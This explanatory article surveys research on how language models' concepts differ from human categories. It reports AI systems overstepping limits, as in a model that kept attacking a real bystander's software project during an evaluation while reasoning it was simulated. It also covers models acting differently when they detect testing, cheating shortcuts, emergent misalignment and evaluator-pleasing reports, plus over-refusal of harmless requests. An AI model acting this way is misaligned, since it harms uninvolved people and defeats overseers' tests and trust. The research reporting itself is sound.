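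The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". On average, these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans, including those from 1933. But when asked about African Americans directly, most of the models gave descriptions more positive than any of those stereotypes.

The associations also affected decisions. The models were less likely to match speakers of African American English with jobs, and the jobs least often matched with these speakers, such as professor and economist, require a degree. In an imaginary murder trial, the models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They concluded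 that the results are not explained by a general bias against dialects or nonstandard text.

People notice dialects too, and many hold the same prejudices. The models' distinction is a split relative to the standard that employers and courts should apply, which is to treat two statements with the same meaning as the same evidence. A bias test that names racial groups wouldn't detect this distinction, because the models answered direct questions favorably. Training with human feedback widened the gap between their direct answers and their hidden associations.

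Later work finds the effect in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning on 12 traits. The bias was stronger when a model rated the two tweets together than when it rated them separately, though the increase was not consistent across other Llama models. A test that shows one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks job applicants. The paper also cites research that found similar prejudice against some German dialects.

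Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that making the dialect explicit increased the bias. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about a racial group in general, while in the later study, the model saw a dialect label alongside a tweet it could still read. They also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The training reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

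Ordinary test data would contain few cases of this kind. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents in major text collections. At the higher figure, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about two.

### Tests and real use

Testers want a model to behave the same way whether a request comes from a test or from a real user. If its behavior depends on that difference, collecting more test cases can't solve the problem, because the test includes no requests from real users, which are the only requests the model will get afterward.

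Many models represent something close to this distinction. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the probe distinguished real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models seldom mentioned testing in their answers, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether they would. A tester who reads only the answers could therefore miss the distinction.

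A model that seems to separate tests from real use may be sorting by something else. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) measured how well 37 open models could pick out test conversations. The best had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. The study then varied the format of the prompts separately from their purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.62, and two models that had done fairly well fell to about chance. Those two mostly classified prompts by format, which puts some tests and some real requests in the same category.

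Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18 percent of the plain requests, 12 percent when told the situation was real and 13 percent when told a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by up to 30 percentage points. The "real" and "graded" descriptions had similar effects on average, so the models seem to have responded more to whether the request was serious than to whether it was a test.

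How strongly a model's representations distinguish tests from real use is also a poor guide to how much its behavior will differ between them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1 percent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave better in a test because testers are watching, or worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

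In Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The important distinction for these models was therefore finer than the one between tests and real use.

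*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports a different result from a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. The result doesn't contradict the OpenAI study, because peralice calls the work very tentative and the added line hints at what the benchmark measures as well as telling the model that it is in a benchmark.

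More realistic tests can help. In Williams and colleagues' simulations with real conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in actual use. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that some suspicion may be unavoidable. Many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models, so the task itself is a clue that the model is being tested. Monitoring models in real use is the natural backup, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

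### Mistaking a coarse concept for a preference

A split can also mislead a system that learns what people want from their behavior. The system may treat a person as aware of every option it represents, and so count an option the person didn't notice as one they rejected. For example, if someone doesn't apply for a benefit because they don't know they are eligible, the system might infer that they don't want the money.

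Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied this with simple mazes in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. A walker prefers either a pink goal or a yellow one. Blue blocks stand in the way, but some contain light blue squares, called notches, that the walker can pass through. Some walkers know this. Others treat every block as solid, so they put notches and walls in one category, while the observer's map separates them.

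The observer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behavior to the rewards that would explain it. The standard version assumes that the walker plans with the true map. The alternative in the study estimates the reward R and the walker's own picture of the maze, C, together:

P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) · P(R, C)

Suppose a walker goes to the pink goal in one maze and to the yellow goal in two others, where the only way to the pink goal is through a notch. Assume that walkers choose their favorite goal nine times in ten when they see a way to both, and always go to the yellow goal when they see no way to the pink one.

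| Walker prefers | Knows about notches | Probability of these three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Yellow | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Pink | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard observer considers only the first two rows and concludes with 90 percent confidence that the walker prefers yellow. If all four rows start out equally likely, the joint observer assigns pink a probability of 0.909 / 1.09, or 83 percent.

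The simulations showed the same pattern. Both observers did well when the walker knew about notches. When a walker who preferred pink didn't know about them, the standard observer was confidently wrong and the joint observer was right, even though the walker had reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In that difficult case, 70 percent correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. People's answers correlated with the joint observer's at 0.97 and with the standard observer's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. Rane and colleagues also warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches, and asked them whether each walker knew about the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for another person's coarser concepts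 when prompted, but it doesn't measure how often they do so unprompted.

The paper also gives a mathematical upper limit on how much reward an observer could lose by ignoring the walker's picture of the maze. The limit grows with the mismatch between the two pictures and with how much future rewards count, but it is too loose to be of much use here. If each step's reward counts for 90 percent of the one before, and the walker believes that an open notch is solid, the limit is 180 times the largest possible reward for one step. The total rewards of any two plans can differ by at most 20 times that amount. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the simulations.

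The joint observer had an easy task because the researchers had told it which feature the walker might overlook. Outside a maze, people might overlook countless features, and Rane and colleagues accept that a fixed list would not be enough. A more flexible observer could also make the opposite mistake of assuming ignorance too readily. Someone who avoids a shortcut may know about it and dislike it, and the observer would then override a real preference.

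### When a split matters

Removing every distinction that a model draws within a human category would often make the model worse. A single label for lung cancer covers tumors that differ in appearance and location, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that human experts work hard to learn the rare and dangerous variants of a disease. A model that separated these variants would be more useful than one that followed the label. Rane and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players with a move he said no human would have made. When a model's distinction is useful, it may be better to refine the human labels or teach people the distinction.

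Many splits, such as the extra classes inside Yang and colleagues' image network, also have no effect on what a model does. A split matters for a test result when the model behaves differently on the subtypes and their shares change. If the model in the first example failed on the subtype 0.2 percent of the time instead of 60 percent, the subtype's growth to 20 percent of use would raise the overall failure rate only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

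The number of bits a split adds to H(M|P) is a poor guide to its importance. A subtype that makes up 1 percent of a human category adds only about 0.08 bits, even if the model nearly always fails on it. An even split between indoor and outdoor dogs adds a full bit, though it may have no practical effect.

A split can matter even when the mix of subtypes stays the same and the average failure rate is accurate. A low average can hide failures that all fall on speakers of one dialect, or a rare subtype in which each failure does serious harm. When a system learns what people want, even a correct distinction causes harm if the system assumes that the person was making it too.

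Testers can check a suspected split with pairs of cases that differ only in the feature thought to cause it, as Hofmann and colleagues did with dialect. To find splits nobody suspects, they can look for patterns in the model's errors or cluster its representations. Both of these methods can miss a subtype absent from the test data, and a person still has to recognize what the cases in a cluster have in common.

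## When a model treats as one what people separate

If a model responds the same way to cases that people distinguish, what it learns about one case can change how it handles the others, even where the lesson doesn't apply.

A model that gives the same response to two kinds of case may lack the distinction between them, meaning that its internal activity doesn't differ consistently from one kind to the other. Or it may represent the distinction but still respond the same way, as Yang and colleagues' image network did when it gave one label to two classes that its representations still separated.

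The remedy depends on whether the model has the distinction at all. A model that can't tell wolves from foxes needs better information, such as sharper pictures or more training on both animals. Until then, correcting its answers one at a time is futile, because every correction about a wolf also changes its answer about foxes. If 60 percent of the animals are wolves, the best it can do is call them all wolves and be right 60 percent of the time. A model that has the distinction only needs to learn to use it, and a modest number of examples in which the right answer depends on the difference may be enough.

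Testers can look for a distinction that a model may have but not use by applying a probe, rewording a question or asking the same question several times. If one of these methods finds the distinction, that is good evidence that the model has it, provided luck doesn't explain the result. Failing to find it is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, since another method might still succeed.

### Insecure code and general misconduct

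Betley, Tan and colleagues describe the best-known case of a model applying a lesson too broadly in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, here 6,000 coding requests. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests, as intended. But it also wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone who had had enough of their husband.

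On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave answers of this kind 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a rate of about 50 percent for the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

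The effect seems to depend on the intention that the training examples suggest. In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, so the code alone is not responsible.

The effect also differs from a general loss of restraint. Models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with such requests didn't show the same broad misconduct.

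*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this result. They expected the models to learn a narrower lesson. Their answers show what they believed about models and are only indirect evidence of how people categorize misconduct.

### Forcing the narrow lesson

Soligo and colleagues asked why a model doesn't learn only the task it is trained on. They trained a model on bad medical advice, which causes broad misconduct more reliably than insecure code does. After 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

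Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not separate bad medical advice from general misconduct. The misconduct still appeared when only a sixth of the examples were bad. It disappeared when the researchers diluted the bad advice about twelvefold, but at that level the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time, so it had hardly learned that behavior either.

They succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's behavior outside medicine. The quantity to minimize was

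L = L_medical + λ · D

L_medical is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the example answers. D measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities diverge from the original model's on questions about other subjects. It is the same measure that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to compare a student model with its teacher. λ sets the weight of D. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

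So the model could separate medicine from everything else. It had the distinction, and ordinary fine-tuning did not make use of it.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in two ways. One was efficiency, where an efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the model's parameters. To measure this, they scaled the fine-tuning changes up and down and recorded the loss on the medical examples at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and usually needed a smaller change to do so.

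A stable solution keeps working when something disturbs it. If x is the change that fine-tuning made and y is a random change of the same size at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

This rotates the change without altering its size. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. For every ε they tried, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. In a further test, a model that had learned the narrow solution became generally misaligned after they removed the penalty and continued training it on the same medical examples.

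The lower loss is puzzling because a willingness to praise dictators should not help a model predict bad medical advice. One conjecture is that the narrow solution needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and that the loss heavily penalizes the cases this check misses. Suppose a narrow model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.95 on 95 percent of medical questions, but only 0.01 on the 5 percent that its check misses. Its average loss is 0.40 bits. A general model that gives the answer a probability of 0.8 every time has a loss of 0.32 bits, although it is less confident on average. However, language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so it's unclear why the check would fail so often. Another possibility is that a rule without a condition is easier to learn.

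With a weaker penalty, a model could give no misaligned answers on the general questions and so appear to have learned only the narrow lesson. When the researchers scaled up the changes training had made to its parameters, it did give misaligned answers. The model had still learned the general lesson, but the penalty had kept it too weak to show up in the test.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an easier way to reach the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. No schedule clearly improved the model's general behavior at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their experiments across models and subjects, misconduct grew as the loss fell, so stopping training early would reduce misconduct mainly because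 the model would have learned less of the task.

### Is this a merged category?

Whether a model has merged categories depends on which human categories it is compared with. Suppose a model treats four equally common kinds of misconduct as one: insecure code, bad medical advice, praise for dictators and encouragement to commit crimes. If people sort them by subject, H(P|M) is 2 bits. But people may put all four under "malicious" if they sort by the character of whoever would do such things, in which case H(P|M) is 0.

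People infer bad character from one bad act. Someone who learned that a doctor had deliberately poisoned a patient would not trust that doctor with their savings, but would excuse a programmer who wrote insecure code for a security class. The control experiment found the same exception in GPT-4o. In this respect, the model's generalization follows a human category quite well.

But people generalize from bad acts within limits. A programmer who hides flaws in other people's software is plausibly dishonest, but few people would infer that the programmer wants humanity enslaved. The fine-tuning examples also show one kind of act thousands of times without giving a motive, and a person who saw them might suspect incompetence. Because people also link one kind of misconduct with another, the model's merging of categories is clearest in how far it generalizes beyond the evidence.

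Some evidence suggests that the model already has a shared representation for these kinds of misconduct before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activity shared by four unrelated subjects. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misconduct fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misconduct in up to 45.4 percent of answers.

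Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a single switch to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's representations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and examples. They averaged the scores of prompts at similar distances, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Zhang and colleagues used the model's earlier activity to predict scores for individual questions and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation.

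Li and colleagues also found that rewriting the examples in a different format, advice as code or code as advice, cut the rate of misconduct by about half on average, even though the content was unchanged. In one model, the direction associated with misconduct after training on bad medical advice closely resembled the one for risky financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but not the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misconduct.

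These findings limit Soligo and colleagues' claim that different fine-tuned models arrive at the same representation of general misalignment. The claim holds well for examples written as advice, but not across formats. Behavior also differed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), where models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

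Some of the misconduct may come from a loss of earlier safety training rather than from a merged category. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misconduct, but the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers contain no bad character to generalize from, so the models were probably losing some of their safety training. If an experiment on bad advice has no comparison with good advice in the same style, its measure of the merge will include this loss.

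The model's category therefore seems to have more and less typical members, much as human categories do. Bad advice on one subject strongly affects nearby subjects and questions in the same format, and affects distant ones less. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads as far as it does.

### Correcting the model with good examples

Training a model on examples of good behavior can appear to correct broad misconduct much better than it does. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore its good behavior, which then survived another round of bad examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad examples could misalign the model again. The model may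 have partly learned an unintended association between good behavior and long answers.

Larger corrections can leave a different gap. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second round greatly reduced misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they still appeared occasionally on prompts that resembled the insecure-code examples. The correction had turned a merge into a split, because the model now behaved worse than usual on a kind of prompt that people would not think to test separately, such as a harmless question in the format of a coding task.

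Good examples therefore have to match the bad ones in length and style, and cover the original training format, ordinary conversation, and the subjects the lesson has spread to. More examples of good medical advice, for instance, would do little to show whether the model still recommends crimes.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Models can also refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer wants to close a program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" groups this request with violent ones.

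XSTest, a test that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this kind of over-refusal. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest to study refusal in a small open model, and describes the test as 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe prompts. Both sets are necessary because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the unsafe prompts alone.

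The two refusal rates also help identify the problem. A model that refuses 90 percent of the unsafe prompts and 88 percent of the safe ones hardly distinguishes the two kinds in its answers. A model that refuses 98 percent of the unsafe prompts and 30 percent of the safe ones separates most of the pairs and may only be too cautious in doubtful cases. A developer could make the second model less cautious and lose little safety, but the same adjustment to the first would make it answer harmful and harmless requests alike. The first model needs examples that pair similar requests that have different correct answers. A probe could show whether it already represents the difference.

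XSTest is old by the field's standards, and newer models may have been trained on its prompts, so a good score today is weak evidence that a model would handle similar new requests.

Training a model to change its refusals on one subject can also change them on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, trained two small open models to stop refusing requests about either cybersecurity or safety. Training that removes a behavior or a piece of knowledge is called unlearning. They then measured refusals in seven areas, including privacy, bias and medical or legal questions. The models became more compliant on the target subject, but could also become more compliant in areas the training had not covered. The effect spread further when the training removed refusals about safety than when it removed those about cybersecurity.

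The subjects most affected were those whose early-layer representations were closest to the target. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about distance, although the two groups trained their models to do different things. It also fits the evidence that a single direction can make a model more or less likely to refuse, since changing something that many subjects share would affect them all.

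Mushtaq and colleagues largely undid the spread by adding a small set of examples from the affected areas, while keeping refusals low on the target subject. Their models therefore had enough information to treat the areas differently. A developer who wants a model to answer more harmless questions about computer security should include examples from other areas where it must keep refusing, and test it on areas that neither set of examples covers.

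### Easy things that models fail to see

Visual questions offer better candidates for distinctions that a model lacks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the models had to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. For another, they had to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

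Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, and succeeded on every group when they were allowed four tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy pictures in general.

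The perfect scores over several tries suggest that the best models mostly have the distinctions but use them unreliably. But on the few questions that a model usually gets wrong, one correct answer is weak evidence that it has the distinction. If a model can't detect the steam and guesses three, four or five mugs at random, it has an 80 percent chance of being right at least once in four tries. A better test is whether it beats chance over many variants of the picture.

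*HumanSightBench* (2026) contains more persistent failures. All eight models originally tested got 461 of its 2,876 questions (16 percent) wrong in all three runs, which makes 24 failed attempts per question. If every attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, only 8 percent of questions would go unsolved, so many of these 461 must be close to impossible for the models. Some may have faulty reference answers. The others are the natural place to look for distinctions the models lack, although a probe might still recover a distinction that the answers don't show, as one did for the squiggles in *Seen but Unsaid*.

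The researchers later added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of the test's 21 abilities but ranked behind Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colors. A model that does better overall can therefore make coarser distinctions in a particular area.

Different models often fail in the same way. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 wrong answers by 24 models to questions that require visual intuition. In 53 percent of cases, the model misjudged something visible, such as the size of an object or the direction it faced. Only 5 percent were failures of abstract reasoning. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. These merges are therefore more widely shared than a model's metamers, which tend to be specific to that model. Taking a vote among several models would not correct a mistake that most of them make.

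How well a correction works depends on where the model loses the information. If the part that processes images represents steaming and steamless mugs alike, training only the language part on more examples will just make the model's guesses more plausible, perhaps because it learns that four is a common answer. Fixing the error requires training that changes the image-processing part, or a closer view of each mug. If the representations do contain the steam, training the language part on pairs of pictures that differ only in the steam has a good chance of working, because the model can't get the answer from anything else in the picture.

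### Distinctions that a model states but does not act on

The hardest case to classify occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. In October it published a study of the model's behavior, for which it replayed the situation in a simulation.

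In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the replay just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

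With about four additions, the model's answers more often than not described an attack as harmful and out of bounds, but its behavior didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run observed. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

M separates a real bystander from a simulated target when it comes from the model's answers, but merges them when it comes from the model's actions. The answers show that the model can draw the distinction from the information it had, which rules out the simplest explanation for the merging, that the model lacks the concept of an uninvolved person.

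They don't show that the distinction was active while the model was working. A question about the maintainer prompts the model to consider who the maintainer is, but nothing in the task does. Among the models that attacked, 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, a model may have had all the facts without connecting them. Probing the model's activity during the task, when no one has asked the question, would help test this.

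Some of the conduct looks more like misclassification than a failure to distinguish real people from simulated ones. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons that didn't support this. For example, it took signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence of an AI persona, although plenty of human programmers use them. In such runs, the model did distinguish the two categories but put the maintainer in the wrong one. All its mistakes allowed the task to continue, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as motivated reasoning. Anthropic similarly found, in its review of separate incidents, that Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

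The gap was largest in Mythos 5, but six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked under conditions in which they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

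They suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They did not test this, because doing so would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

If that explanation is right, examples of correct answers to questions about harm would add little, because the model already answers most such questions correctly. It would need examples in which it is well into a task, an attack is the quickest way to finish, and the right action is to stop. The facts that make the attack wrong should appear among the ordinary details of the work, with no question pointing to them. Testers would have to score the model's actions and vary the scenarios enough that it can't learn to behave well only in situations like the replay.

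## Communicating when the categories differ

People want a model to report its findings in words they understand. They also want to describe a situation in their own words and predict from that description what the model will do. A model can meet either demand without meeting the other.

### Two demands

A model can report accurately in human terms only if its own categories determine the human ones, which means H(P|M) must be zero. A model that splits a human category can still meet this condition. For example, a model that separates indoor dogs from snow dogs can call both of them "dog". But if a model merges wolves and foxes into a single category, it can only guess which of the two a picture shows.

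People can predict the model's category from a human category only if the human category determines it, which means H(M|P) must be zero. Merging wolves and foxes doesn't prevent this, because anyone who knows that a picture shows a fox also knows that the model will put it in the combined category. Splitting dogs into two categories makes the prediction uncertain, because the word "dog" doesn't specify which one the model will use.

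The table applies this to the twelve pictures from the start. It gives the average number of correct answers with the best possible guessing.

| The model's groups | Model reports the right animal | People predict the right model group |
|---|---|---|
| dogs; wolves; foxes | 12 | 12 |
| indoor dogs; snow dogs; wolves; foxes | 12 | 9 |
| dogs; wolves with foxes | 9 | 12 |
| indoor dogs; snow dogs with wolves; foxes | 9 | 9 |

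These results depend on how a researcher reads the model's categories, and the appropriate reading depends on whether the goal is to learn what the model could report or to predict what it will do. What a model could report depends on the distinctions in its internal activity, including those its answers don't yet show. With some further training, Yang and colleagues' image network could probably report all ten classes instead of its five labels. Predicting what a model will do requires only the distinctions that affect its behavior.

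When a model splits a human category, people can make their own categories finer by learning to say "dog on snow", but no choice of words will help when the model's internal activity merges categories that people keep separate.

### Reports that match the evaluator instead of the facts

Even when a model could report the human category, training may not make it do so. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask the questions. The goal is to train a model to report the information it has, including information those people can't check.

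In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the problem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore seems like a natural way to train for honesty.

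People can only reward answers that they judge to be true. Suppose an engineer labels a thousand pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A model trained on these labels could learn to identify code that is correct or code that the engineer would call correct. These categories are different but have the same members in the training set, so a model that learned either one would score perfectly. If later code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, the honest model would label it faulty and the other would label it correct.

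Friedl and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any training method that rewards the evaluator's best guess and has no preference among models that perform perfectly in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the model can learn, every fully capable model simulates the evaluator, because honest answers lose reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.

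The theorem establishes a possibility but not how likely it is. It does not rule out methods for choosing between models that perform perfectly, for instance by inspecting a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such methods to provide feedback.

They also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers to one of these variables in a shared language. The risk of dishonesty therefore exists even when the categories match, and when they differ, it may also be unclear what an honest answer would be. A model that has never distinguished wolves from foxes has no belief about which of them it is looking at. It could honestly answer "a wolf or a fox", but not on a form that accepts only one animal.

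### Translating between sets of features

A more constructive approach starts from what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study how to infer people's values from their feedback when they sometimes misjudge what an AI system has done. Rane and colleagues' joint observer did something similar for a walker who overlooked openings in a maze.

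Lang and Forré assume that people judge behavior by its features and that each feature adds to the total. If e_i is how strongly the evaluator believes feature i to be present, and r_i is how much the evaluator values that feature, then

rating = Σ e_i · r_i

The true value of the behavior has the same form, with the actual strength s_i of each feature in place of the believed strength e_i. Someone who knows the e_i can solve for the r_i and then calculate the true value. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a child, Alice, who rates four stories.

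| Story | Rule-breaking | Events out of order | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting three times story B's row from story D's row leaves −1 unit of moral lessons and a rating of 4 − 3 = 1, so Alice values moral lessons at −1. Solving the other rows then gives 2 for events out of order, 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. Four ratings are enough to predict how she would rate any story whose features are known.

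The method fails when the evaluator never notices a feature. If a reviewer misses every security flaw in a set of programs, the reviewer always believes the strength of that feature is zero, so the ratings are consistent with any value the reviewer might place on it. A system trained on them could infer that the reviewer likes security flaws. Adding one program with a flaw that the reviewer does notice is enough to determine the value, even if the reviewer still misses the flaw in another program. In general, the ambiguity disappears when weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs can reproduce every combination of features that can occur.

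All this requires knowing the evaluator's features, and nobody has a full list of them. Lang and Forré show that the model's own features can take their place if a linear translation exists:

s_i = Σ w_ij · t_j

Here t_j is the strength of the model's feature j, and the weights w_ij turn the model's features into human ones. The same weights must also turn the model's simulation of the evaluator's beliefs into the evaluator's actual beliefs. Nobody needs to write these weights down. If they exist, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the value of any behavior described in the model's features, the ratings determine what the person values.

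A concept that the model splits passes this test. If the model has separate features for "indoor dog" and "snow dog", then "dog" is their sum, with a weight of one on each. Concepts that the model merges fail the test. If a wolf and a fox have identical features in the model, any weighted sum of those features is the same for both.

When features can combine, the test is stricter than H(P|M) = 0. Suppose a model has one feature for pets and another for being indoors, and people have the category "animal out of place", which covers pets outdoors and wild animals indoors. The two features fully determine the category, but no weighted sum of them matches it. Each feature would need a weight of 1 for pets outdoors and wild animals indoors to score 1, and a pet indoors would then score 2 instead of 0.

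A finer set of features also leaves at least as much ambiguity as the human set, and sometimes more. In Lang and Forré's example, a robot hand and a button can each be in any square of a four-square grid, giving 16 arrangements. The evaluator cares only whether the hand and the button are in the same square, in neighboring squares or diagonally opposite, and sees the scene from below, so some mirror images look identical. A model that represents all 16 arrangements separately could assign pressing a value of 1 in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image. The two values cancel in the evaluator's ratings, so no feedback can rule them out. The ambiguity disappears if the model is built to give mirror images and rotations the same value. When a model has finer categories than ours, we may therefore need to specify which of its extra distinctions don't matter to us.

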